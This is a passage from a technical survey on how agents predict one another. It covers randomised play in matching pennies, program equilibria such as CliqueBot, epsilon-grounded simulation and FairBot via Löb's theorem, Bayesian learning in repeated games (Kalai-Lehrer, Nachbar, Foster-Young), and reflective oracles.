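But by randomizing, the mismatcher also gives up any chance of doing better. If it could reproduce the matcher's forecast, it would win every round. Scriven calculated the loss from randomizing instead as $u/n$, where $u$ is the value of surprising the predictor and $n$ is the number of alternatives. With two alternatives the mismatcher loses half of $u$, and with ten it loses only a tenth.

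Randomising works only if the opponent cannot compute the tosses before it has to move. Scriven noted that dice are predictable in principle, though not in a sense that would interest a working scientist, and that a quantum device would avoid even this objection. A program without such a device can stretch a short number, called a seed, into a long sequence of bits that look random. If the opponent can read the seed along with the rest of the source code, it can run the same generator and compute every toss. If a seed of 128 bits stays hidden, the opponent would have to search about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities, far more than it could try in a million steps. Cryptographers believe, though they have not proved it, that nobody can break a well-designed generator much faster than by trying every seed. A deterministic generator can therefore serve as the coin if predicting it takes more computation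 than the opponent can do.

Randomising doesn't rescue Scriven's thesis, because he wanted an unpredictability that did not depend on chance in physics. Lewis and Richardson remark that a randomiser makes the avoider as unpredictable as anything else but no more so.

It does make it possible for both players to be right about probabilities. Scriven denied that statistical forecasts were any safer than exact ones. If the predictor expects the chooser to take one of two alternatives $r$% of the time, he argued, the chooser can take it $(100 - r)$% of the time. But if $r$ is 50, this changes nothing, and in matching pennies the mismatcher has no reason to depart from 50% in any other way when the matcher also tosses a fair coin. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game. (A reflective oracle depends on the same kind of even odds when a program asks about its own move in order to do the opposite.)

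### Programs that have something to gain from being predictable

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program may benefit if its opponent can foresee that it will cooperate. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players submit programs that read each other's source code before moving. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. Defection still earns a point more than cooperation against any fixed move, but submitting a different program may also change the opponent's move. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such games open-source game theory.

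Tennenholtz's own solution doesn't use prediction. His program, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 points each. Anyone who submits a different program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1 point, so the pair is a program equilibrium. But this equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++.

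A more robust program would base its choice on what the opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. An obvious way to do this is to run the opponent's code and cooperate if it cooperates, but two programs that do this run each other forever, as A and B did. Researchers have found two ways to avoid this loop, one using randomness and the other using proofs.

### Simulation with a random stop

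Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, keeps the simulation but has the program skip it with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and cooperate without looking at its opponent's code. Otherwise, the program runs that code with its own code as input and copies the resulting move.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05, and let two copies of the program meet. Each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the expected number of levels is $1/0.05 = 20$, including the program that is actually playing. The running times no longer contradict each other. If each level takes $t$ steps of its own, the expected running time $E$ satisfies

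$$E = t + 0.95\,E$$

which gives $E = 20t$. The program at the deepest level cooperates without looking. The one above it sees cooperation and copies it, and so does each of the others up to the top. Two copies therefore cooperate with certainty, although each of them has only a 5% chance of cooperating unconditionally.

The number of levels exceeds 20 in about 36% of matches and 100 in about 0.6%, so a program with a hard deadline will occasionally miss it. The calculation assumes that every level takes the same time, which is true if the programs call each other's code directly. If each level ran inside an interpreter that doubled the running time of everything below it, the expected time would be infinite, because each level would take twice as long as the one before and be only 5% less likely to be reached.

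A player who submits a program that always defects gets 3 points when the epsilon-grounded program cooperates blindly and 1 point otherwise, for an average of $0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.1$. Always cooperating would earn 2. Defecting only some of the time also lowers the player's score. With the payoffs used here, a program that defects with probability $q$ gains $q$ points on average from defecting but loses $1.9q$ because the epsilon-grounded program copies the defections in its simulation. The opponent's program can't detect whether it is being simulated, so it can't cooperate only in simulations. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves less to exploit but makes the epsilon-grounded program slower. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the defector gets 1.02 points on average, and two copies of the epsilon-grounded program need an average of 100 levels.

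The random stop removes the regress, but the program still needs enough time to run the opponent's own calculations. Two copies of the program have almost no such calculations to run. But a program with a million steps in total cannot finish simulating an opponent that calculates for a million steps before it examines the other program.

The program in effect plays tit for tat in a simulated repeated game, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Oesterheld shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into single-round programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

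This works less well with three players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider a program that simulates both of its opponents unless it stops. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each program starts 1.9 simulations on average, each of which starts another 1.9. If $h$ is the probability that the whole process comes to an end, then

$$h = \varepsilon + (1 - \varepsilon)\,h^2$$

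because the program either stops at once or needs both simulations to end. The equation has two solutions, $h = 1$ and $h = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, and Cooper and colleagues show that for $\varepsilon$ below one half the probability never gets above the smaller one. At 0.05 this is about 5.3%, so nearly 95% of matches would never finish.

In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a program can punish both opponents by defecting, simulating one of them at random is enough. This method fails when the program has to identify who defected first. A simulated player may defect only in response to the third player's defection in a simulation of its own, and the program running the outer simulation can't distinguish this from defecting first.

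One way to stop programs from simulating each other forever is to limit the depth of simulation in advance. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the count is zero, it chooses its move without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs the other programs on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front, which gives them smaller counts. No chain of simulations can be longer than the original count, so the process ends however many opponents there are. Many of the simulations are duplicates. Storing and reusing their results keeps the expected running time finite, which it may not be if the program repeats them.

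The payoffs such programs can achieve depend on whether they share the random sequence. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that do. These programs have an equilibrium that produces any given set of average payoffs, as long as the players could reach those payoffs together and each player gets more than the others could hold them down to.

Without shared randomness the programs achieve less. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a player who has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to a second player. Money sent doubles to 6 dollars, and the second player either keeps it all or returns 4 and keeps 2. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's once and sends the money only if the simulated player returns its share. If the second player is greedy with probability $q$, the simulation comes out fair with probability $1 - q$, independently of what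 happens in the real game. The second player's average payoff is then

$$(1 - q)(2 + 4q)$$

At $q = 1/4$ this is 2.25 dollars, more than the 2 dollars from fair play. Checking several levels of simulation doesn't help, because the greedy program can base its choice on a random number that is the same at every level. But in this game the second player's program can return the money without simulating anyone, so the first program can safely run it twice with independent random numbers. If the first program sends the money only when both runs are fair, the payoff for greed becomes $(1-q)^2(2+4q)$, which is never above 2 dollars.

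This solution doesn't work in every game. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Simulation-based programs cannot achieve full cooperation in this game if they have no shared randomness and cannot punish by refusing to halt. Programs that compare texts, as CliqueBot does, could sustain full cooperation. It is an open question which equilibria simulation can support in general.

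### Searching for a proof

A program can also try to prove that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot with limit $k$ searches for a proof of at most $k$ characters that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are written in a formal system that can express statements about what programs do, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

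The limit on proof length can decide the outcome even when the opponent's move is obvious. Critch and colleagues describe CUPOD, a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

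As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it. For a large enough $k$, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do. All of them either answered that both would defect, because each would wait for the other until the search ran out, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

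The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove the statement "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true", then the system can prove $p$. Let $p$ be the statement that two FairBots cooperate. Then "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true" follows from their code, at least if they have no limit on the length of proofs. By Löb's theorem, $p$ is provable, so they find the proof and cooperate.

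A FairBot without a limit may never halt, so Critch proved a version for bounded proofs. Write $\Box_n\,\phi$ for "$\phi$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves". Let $p(k)$ be a statement about a number $k$, and let $f(k)$ be a limit on length that grows fast enough with $k$. Then

$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k:\ \Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k), \quad\text{then for some } \hat{k}\,,\ \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}:\ p(k)$$

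For FairBot, $p(k)$ is the statement that FairBot with limit $k$ cooperates with its copy, and $f(k) = k$. The code guarantees that if $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes $p(k)$ true. This satisfies the theorem's assumption, so the two copies cooperate for every $k$ above $\hat{k}$.

How fast $f$ has to grow comes out of the proof, which relies on a self-referring statement $\psi(k)$. The system can construct it by much the same use of quotation that lets a program print its own text:

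$$\psi(k) \leftrightarrow \bigl(\Box_{g(k)}\,\psi(k) \to p(k)\bigr)$$

$\psi(k)$ is equivalent to the statement that if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$ is true. Here $g(k)$ grows faster than $\log k$ but much more slowly than $f(k)$.

Suppose that for some large $k$ there is such a proof of $\psi(k)$. The system can then check the proof and prove that it exists. Let $\mathcal{E}(n)$ be the number of characters this takes for a proof of length $n$. From the conditional $\psi(k)$ and the fact that its condition holds, the system can derive $p(k)$. The whole derivation takes roughly $g(k) + \mathcal{E}(g(k))$ characters, plus some multiple of $\log k$, and this total is less than $f(k)$ when $k$ is large. So $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters, and by the assumption of the theorem $p(k)$ is true.

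That argument assumed that $\psi(k)$ has a short proof and derived $p(k)$. Since $\psi(k)$ is equivalent to "if $\psi(k)$ has a short proof, then $p(k)$", the argument is a proof of $\psi(k)$. It has a fixed length and covers all large values of $k$. Applying it to a particular $k$ only requires writing down $k$, which takes about $\log k$ digits, so for large $k$ the resulting proof is shorter than $g(k)$. So $\psi(k)$ does have a short proof, and $p(k)$ follows.

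The limit $f(k)$ thus has to outgrow $\mathcal{E}(c \log k)$ for every constant $c$. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$ in a system built for easy checking, in which case any limit that grows faster than $\log k$ is enough. If $\mathcal{E}$ grew exponentially, $\mathcal{E}(c \log k)$ would be a power of $k$, and the proof could be too long for FairBot to find however high the limit was. Suppose the complete proof of cooperation takes $10{,}000 + 1{,}000 \log_2 k$ characters. A limit of 20,000 is too low, because the proof would need about 24,300. With a limit of 25,000, the proof needs about 24,600 and fits. Critch shows that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it for any actual proof system.

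Critch proves that any two programs, even with different code and different limits, cooperate if both limits are high enough and each program cooperates whenever a proof of the other's cooperation exists within its limit. This result also requires each limit to include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. If confirming a proof takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length, an allowance slightly above six times the square of the opponent's length is enough, or about six million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters.

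Diagonalisation does not arise here because neither program does the opposite of what the other predicts. Predicting cooperation leads each program to cooperate, which makes the prediction true. A prediction of defection can fulfil itself in the same way. Two copies of CUPOD each search for a proof that the other defects, and defect if they find one. If $p(k)$ is the statement that they defect, the theorem's assumption holds again, so both defect for large $k$. CUPOD cooperates by default but gets 1 point against its copy, while FairBot defects by default and gets 2 against its own. Both pairs predict each other correctly, and the result depends on which statement the programs try to prove.

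In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked results of this kind in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They also determined the outcome when FairBot plays CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Where an outcome depends on an unresolved question about the length of proofs, they prove that dependence but do not answer the question.

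Even with a bound on proof length, the running time can be unrealistically long. The programs in Critch and colleagues' paper go through all strings of up to $k$ characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and the limit of 25,000 from the illustration, there are about $10^{50{,}000}$ strings. Critch and colleagues expect the results to carry over to programs that search more cleverly. The gap between the length of the proof and the length of the search also lets the programs avoid the regress. A short proof can establish how a search will end, so neither program has to repeat the other's search. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, which seems about right.

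Whether simulation or proof is the better method depends on the opponent. Cooper and colleagues object to proof because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though a program could still run the network. Critch and colleagues respond to the general claim that simulation is more efficient by arguing that a program can outperform mutual simulation if it first tries the hypotheses that would cut short the loop of each reasoning about the other. Programs using either method cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn another point. Oesterheld discusses how to avoid this in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

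*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the two kinds of program also cooperate with each other. If FairBot can prove that an epsilon-grounded opponent cooperates, FairBot cooperates. The opponent then cooperates whether it stops at once or runs FairBot and copies its move, so any such proof would be correct, and Löb's theorem applies as before. Each player needs an accurate copy of the other's code to run or prove theorems about, so these methods don't work for a player who sees only the other's past moves.

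## Learning about other learners

Players who cannot read each other's code may still learn from each other's moves. Suppose the matcher and the mismatcher play one round of matching pennies a day and remember every result. A strategy is now a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history, and each player starts with a prior over the strategies the other might be using. Neither has to simulate the other, which avoids the regress of mutual simulation. But each player's opponent is learning too, so its move tomorrow depends on what it has concluded from the moves it has seen.

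### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that Bayesian players in this position can end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Their players repeat one game forever, see every past move and know their own payoffs. Each maximises the expected sum of its payoffs, with later payoffs counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

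The theorem requires a grain of truth. Let $\mu$ give the probabilities of the possible courses of play under the strategies the players really use, and let $\mu_i$ give their probabilities according to player $i$'s beliefs. For every player $i$ and every event $E$,

$$\mu(E) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu_i(E) > 0$$

A prior that gives any positive weight to the others' actual strategies satisfies this condition. When it holds, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1 there is a time after which play stays within $\varepsilon$ of the play of some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

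The log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures explains most of this. If the matcher's prior for the mismatcher's true strategy is $2^{-20}$, its excess loss over the whole game is at most 20 bits. Forecasting heads at 1/2 when the true probability is 3/4 adds about 0.19 bits to that loss on average, so the matcher can make that error only about 106 times. Its forecasts therefore become accurate in the long run. A best response to an accurate forecast is nearly a best response to the opponent's true strategy, so when both players respond this way to accurate forecasts, they are near an equilibrium.

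However, they learn only what will happen, not what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma is 99% sure that its opponent would respond to a single defection by defecting forever, and assigns the remaining 1% to an opponent that always cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting to find out is not worth the risk. The player never defects, so the two hypotheses always give the same forecast and their odds never change. If the opponent is the unconditional cooperator, the player forgoes a point in every round. The two actual strategies are not an equilibrium, but they produce the same moves as an equilibrium between two players who would both punish defection.

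The infinite horizon also matters. Sandroni and Werlang showed in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition does not imply approximate Nash play in games with a long but finite number of rounds. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that players who also have to learn the rules of the game may do badly even with a grain of truth. If one wrong action can do permanent damage, a Bayesian player may avoid the actions that would have corrected its prior.

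### The grain of truth problem

Kalai and Lehrer assume that the players' beliefs cover the strategies in use. But each player's strategy is a best response to its own prior, so a prior over the opponent's strategies has to cover the opponent's best response to a prior of the same kind. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies for which this works. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state it for any number of players and for games the players may not know. For two players and a known game, let $\mathcal{P}$ be the class, let $w$ be a prior that gives every strategy in $\mathcal{P}$ a positive weight, and let $\xi$ stand for an opponent drawn from $\mathcal{P}$ with those weights. The class contains a grain of truth if, for each player,

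$$\text{some best response to } \xi \text{ is itself in } \mathcal{P}$$

Very small classes can satisfy this trivially. If each player's class contains only its own strategy in some Nash equilibrium, the best response is in the class, but the players have nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for a prior to give every strategy positive weight. At most ten strategies can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have a weight of 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive weight. The infinite sequences of heads and tails alone are uncountable.

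Kalai and Lehrer found a class between these extremes for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $g_t$ be the strategy that cooperates for $t$ rounds or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class contains $g_0, g_1, g_2, \dots$ and $g_\infty$, which never defects first. A player who believes that its opponent is in this class expects the opponent to defect forever once either side has defected, so its best reply from then on is to defect. Its only decision is when to defect first, if ever, so its strategy is some $g_t$ and is in the class whatever its prior.

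With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 when only one defects), cooperating in the current round costs a player one point whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent is still cooperating in the next round, the player can defect then and get 3 instead of 1. Let $d$ be the probability that the opponent defects for the first time in this round or the next. Cooperating once more and then defecting is better than defecting now if

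$$2\delta(1 - d) > 1$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor. For $\delta = 0.9$ this means that $d$ must be below 4/9.

Suppose a player gives $g_\infty$ a prior of 1/2, $g_0$ a prior of 1/4, $g_1$ a prior of 1/8, and so on. At the start $d$ is 3/8, so the player cooperates. Each round of mutual cooperation rules out another early defector, so $d$ keeps falling, first to 1/4 and then to 0.15. The player's best response is therefore $g_\infty$. Two such players cooperate forever, and after ten rounds each gives the other's true strategy a probability above 0.999. A more suspicious player, nearly certain that its opponent will first defect in round 10, would plan to play $g_8$, which first defects in round 9. If it met one of the trusting players, both would defect from round 10 onwards. In either case play settles into an equilibrium.

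However, Leike and colleagues observe that adding tit-for-tat to the class breaks the grain of truth property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Consider a player that gives $g_1$ a probability of about 0.6, tit-for-tat about 0.4, and the rest of the class the small remainder. Its best plan is to cooperate in round 1 and defect in round 2. After round 2 it can tell the two opponents apart, because $g_1$ defects in that round and tit-for-tat cooperates. If the opponent cooperated, the player cooperates from round 3 onward, accepting one round of retaliation.

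Against $g_1$ this plan earns 2 points and then 1 in every later round, a discounted total of 11. Against tit-for-tat it earns 2, 3, 0, and then 2 in every later round, a discounted total of 19.28. Its average is about 14.31, while the best strategies in the class, $g_\infty$ and tit-for-tat, average about 14.06. No strategy in the class behaves like this plan, because every $g_t$ that has defected keeps defecting, and tit-for-tat never defects on an opponent that has just cooperated. Adding the plan to the class doesn't resolve this, because players who think they might be facing it have new best responses.

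### Why a Bayesian player is usually outside its own class

AIXI is the extreme case because it considers only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below, and no program can compute AIXI itself. If two AIXIs play matching pennies, the mismatcher's replies might happen to follow a pattern that a short program could also produce. If they don't, the matcher's environment is outside the class it considers and gets no prior weight, so the bound on its excess loss relative to a predictor that knows the true environment does not apply.

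Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that output, with each action, an estimate of the reward they will earn. Before it starts to act, it searches through proofs up to a fixed length and keeps every such program that it can prove never overestimates. At each decision, it runs each of these programs for at most $t$ steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

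There are about $2^l$ candidates, so with $l = 100$ and $t = 10^6$ a decision takes about $10^{36}$ steps, or more than 30 billion years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second. Each candidate is limited to a million steps, so the policies that AIXItl searches don't include a second AIXItl with the same limits, and none of them can simulate one step by step. Raising $t$ to $10^{36}$ would make room for the original AIXItl, but the new one would need about $10^{66}$ steps, because the running time has a factor of $2^l$ for any $t$. The length limit is less of an obstacle. AIXItl's program hardly grows with $l$ and $t$, so it fits once $l$ is large enough.

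An ordinary Bayesian has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it must run every hypothesis in its mixture. If the matcher and the mismatcher each divide a million steps among a thousand models of the other, each model gets only a thousand steps. Neither player's million-step program can then be among the other's models, though a much faster program might happen to play the same way. Leike and colleagues write that a Bayesian agent "usually needs to be more powerful than its environment".

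Computing time is not the only reason. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) describes players who each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, independently in every round. A player that initially considers all probabilities equally likely forecasts heads with probability $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ after seeing $h$ heads and $t$ tails. This calculation is trivial, and the player's hypotheses include every possible bias. But in matching pennies, the matcher plays whichever side the mismatcher has played more often, and the mismatcher plays the opposite of the side the matcher has played more often. Neither plays heads with a fixed probability, so both are wrong to be certain that the other does.

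If both players choose heads when the counts are equal, the mismatcher opens with one head, five tails and four heads. After ten rounds the matcher has seen five of each and forecasts heads with probability exactly 1/2, as it would for a fair coin. But the mismatcher's moves are fully determined by the history, and they come in runs that grow longer as the game goes on. Nachbar compares each player to someone certain of being more sophisticated than the opponent. He traces the general point to the statistician Philip Dawid, who observed in 1985 that a Bayesian with a sufficiently cautious class of hypotheses forecasts by a rule more complicated than any process in that class.

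### Nachbar's impossibility result

The prisoner's dilemma example worked because defection is always the better move in a single round. Matching pennies has no such move, and in its only equilibrium both players randomise, although a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. Nachbar showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that in many repeated games, players with sufficiently diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. His 2003 paper extends this to players who randomise and settle for nearly optimal strategies. Wyeth and colleagues restate the result as saying that no class of strategies can meet four conditions together.

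Learnability requires that whenever both players use strategies from the class, each player's forecasts of the other's next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing fraction of rounds. If the mismatcher is about to toss a fair coin, an accurate forecast gives tails probability 1/2, and if it is certain to play tails, the forecast must give tails a probability close to 1. Any countable class is learnable from a prior that gives every member positive weight. Some uncountable classes are also learnable, such as the coins of unknown bias.

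Caution and symmetry require the class of strategies to be closed under trivial changes. Nachbar pictures a strategy as a black box that takes the history of play as input and outputs a move. If a player thinks a box is possible, it should also allow for the same box with its outputs relabelled, so that heads becomes tails. If one player could use a box, the other could too.

Purity requires the class to contain, for each strategy that randomises, a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomising one plays with more than some fixed probability. A class containing a strategy that tosses a fair coin might meet this condition by also containing "always heads".

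Finally, consistency requires the class to contain, for each player, strategies arbitrarily close to a best response to that player's beliefs. This is the grain of truth property with a small margin for error.

To see why these conflict, let $s$ be any deterministic strategy in the matcher's class. By caution and symmetry, the mismatcher's class contains a strategy that computes what $s$ will do and plays the other side of the coin, which Nachbar calls the evil twin of $s$. If the matcher follows $s$ against the twin, it loses every round. By learnability, its forecasts become accurate, so eventually it is nearly certain before each round that the next move of $s$ will lose. It then expects a payoff near −1 from that move and near 1 from the opposite one. So $s$ is not close to a best response to the matcher's beliefs, and since $s$ was arbitrary, no deterministic strategy in the class is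 consistent.

The matcher might try a random strategy instead. If a strategy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff, any move that it makes with a probability above $\xi$ can cost at most $\varepsilon/\xi$. Purity provides a deterministic strategy that makes only such moves, and its losses over the whole game add up to at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\delta)\,\xi}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $\xi = 0.1$, this is 0.1. If the random strategy could come arbitrarily close to optimal, the deterministic one could too, but the evil twin example has already shown that it can't.

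The argument does not depend on the players having opposed interests. If two people meet in a corridor every day and each wants to step to the opposite side from the other, the evil twin of a strategy is an identical copy of it, and the two block each other forever. Nachbar's theorem covers every game in which the most a player can guarantee itself with one fixed move is less than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to when the player knows the opponent's probabilities. In matching pennies these amounts are −1 and 0. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem also covers any game in which no move is always at least as good as the alternatives. The prisoner's dilemma is exempt because defection is always at least as good as cooperation.

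Agents of comparable size run into this problem because caution and symmetry are such natural properties. Any class of strategies defined by a limit on complexity has both, including the strategies that remember only the last $k$ rounds, those of finite automata, and those of all programs with access to coin tosses. A player that assumes its opponent can run whatever it could run itself has beliefs with these properties. Making one player's class richer doesn't necessarily help. Nachbar gives the example of deterministic finite automata for one player and all deterministic programs for the other, which violates symmetry but is still inconsistent for any beliefs from which the players can learn.

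The theorem does not rule out every class with a grain of truth. The strategies of a Nash equilibrium are learnable and consistent, and the theorem allows this because they are not cautious enough to meet its conditions. Nachbar concludes that consistency requires building some equilibrium assumption into the players' beliefs, though not necessarily one that restricts them to the actual strategies. He defined caution without regard to payoffs, and he leaves open whether a prudent player that considered what its opponent wants might reasonably hold narrower beliefs. His learnability condition is also stronger than convergence requires, because players who optimise only have to learn to predict optimal play. The theorem also does not apply to learners that depart from Bayesian updating. Purity looks like the most technical of the four conditions, and it is the one violated by the class that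 Wyeth and colleagues built from a reflective oracle.

### Players who are unsure of each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, change the payoffs of matching pennies and assume nothing about the players' priors or even about whether the players are Bayesian. The loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. Each player knows its own tastes but not the other's.

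As in the contest between programs, the two forecasts can both be good only if at least one player randomises its choice of side. But a player that strictly maximises its payoff randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected value.

Suppose the mismatcher gets 1.01 for winning with heads, 1 for winning with tails, and −1 for losing. If it expects the matcher to play heads with probability $p$, the two sides are equally good when

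$$-p + 1.01(1-p) = p - (1-p)$$

which gives $p = 201/401$, or about 0.50125. At a forecast of 0.5012 the mismatcher must play heads, and at 0.5013 it must play tails.

The forecast can depend only on past moves and the players' initial beliefs, and there are only countably many finite histories. If nature draws the payoffs from a continuous range before the game begins, the probability that any of these forecasts makes a player exactly indifferent between actions is zero. So neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them has made a bad forecast.

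James Jordan used an argument of this kind in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Patient players are harder to analyse, because they might find predictable patterns of threats and rewards that involve no randomising. A patient player can also be indifferent between two long plans without being indifferent between two moves in a single round. Foster and Young first suppose that both players learn to predict. There must then be a stretch of $m$ rounds in which both forecast well. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and each can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin, so neither can expect much more than zero. If one player were nearly certain to play a particular side, the other would foresee it and expect a substantial gain, so both must randomise throughout the stretch.

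But then each player is indifferent between playing heads for all $m$ rounds and playing tails for all of them, playing optimally afterwards in either case. If $m is large enough, raising the payoffs for heads while holding the others fixed always increases the value of the first plan relative to the second, so the plans have equal value for at most one level of those payoffs. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing on that level. So for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem holds for any discount factors below 1, provided the range of the payoffs is small enough. It covers all learning rules based only on observed moves, so no choice of prior can restore the grain of truth in these games.

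An outside observer may still see regularities that the players cannot use. The players who modeled each other as coins of unknown bias played long, fully determined runs, but over time each player's share of heads approaches one half, as in the equilibrium. Foster and Young mention this kind of convergence, and their theorem does not rule it out.

The theorem also requires the players to optimise exactly. If both tossed fair coins in the game with the 1.01 payoff, their forecasts would be right in every round, and the mismatcher would lose only 0.0025 points a round compared with its best response. A player that tolerates a loss this small can randomise. Nachbar's theorem applies even to players who tolerate small losses, as long as his other conditions hold, so it is the more serious obstacle for bounded agents, who can rarely optimise exactly. Foster and Young's argument also needs payoffs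 that can take any real value and forecasts that do not adjust to them. In the class that Wyeth and colleagues construct, programs compute the payoffs, and the players' shared oracle can make the two sides of the coin exactly equal in value.

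## Reflective oracles

The strategies in Wyeth and colleagues' class are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, a randomising device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device because game theory describes players separately from everything else in a game, although real players are ordinary parts of the world. Treating players as ordinary programs leads back to the contradiction in matching pennies, where two deterministic players cannot both predict each other and act on the prediction. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops, doesn't remove the contradiction, because the opponent would use one too, and a halting oracle can't answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

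### Questions and answers

A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program $M$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. It asks whether $M$, run on $x$, returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. $M$ can toss coins, and it can put questions to the same oracle, including questions about itself. Write $M^O(x)$ for the output of $M$ when it uses the oracle $O$. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it has to obey two rules:

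$$P(M^O(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 1$$

$$P(M^O(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers } 0$$

If neither rule applies, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. When a program repeats a question, the oracle answers independently each time.

Suppose $M$ returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for any threshold below 0.3 and 0 for any threshold above 0.5. Leike and colleagues let it randomise arbitrarily for thresholds in between. Wyeth and colleagues require it to switch from 1 to 0 at a single point $q$ in this range, and to randomise only when the threshold is exactly $q$. If $q$ is 0.4, the oracle answers as if $M$ always halted and returned 1 with probability 0.4, which in effect splits the 0.2 probability of running forever equally between the two outputs.

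A program can find $q$ by bisection, asking first about a threshold of 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions locate $q$ to within a thousandth, and the program never has to run $M$.

If $M$ always halts, the only threshold at which the oracle has any freedom is the true probability. It needs that freedom because of programs that ask about themselves. Let $M$ ask which output it is more likely to give, and then give the other one. It does this by asking whether it returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and returning 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. This is the player $D$ that defeated every predictor, except that it now consults an oracle instead of running a predictor's code. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $a$, then $M$ returns 1 with probability $1 - a$. There are three cases:

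- If $1 - a$ is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1. But then $a = 1$ and $1 - a = 0$, a contradiction.
- If $1 - a$ is below 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0. But then $a = 0$ and $1 - a = 1$, also a contradiction.
- If $1 - a$ is exactly 1/2, the oracle may randomise, and $a = 1/2$ is consistent.

So every reflective oracle answers this question by tossing a fair coin, and $M$ returns each output half the time. Even if $M$ queries the oracle 1,001 times and returns the opposite of the majority answer, the only consistent value of $a$ is still 1/2.

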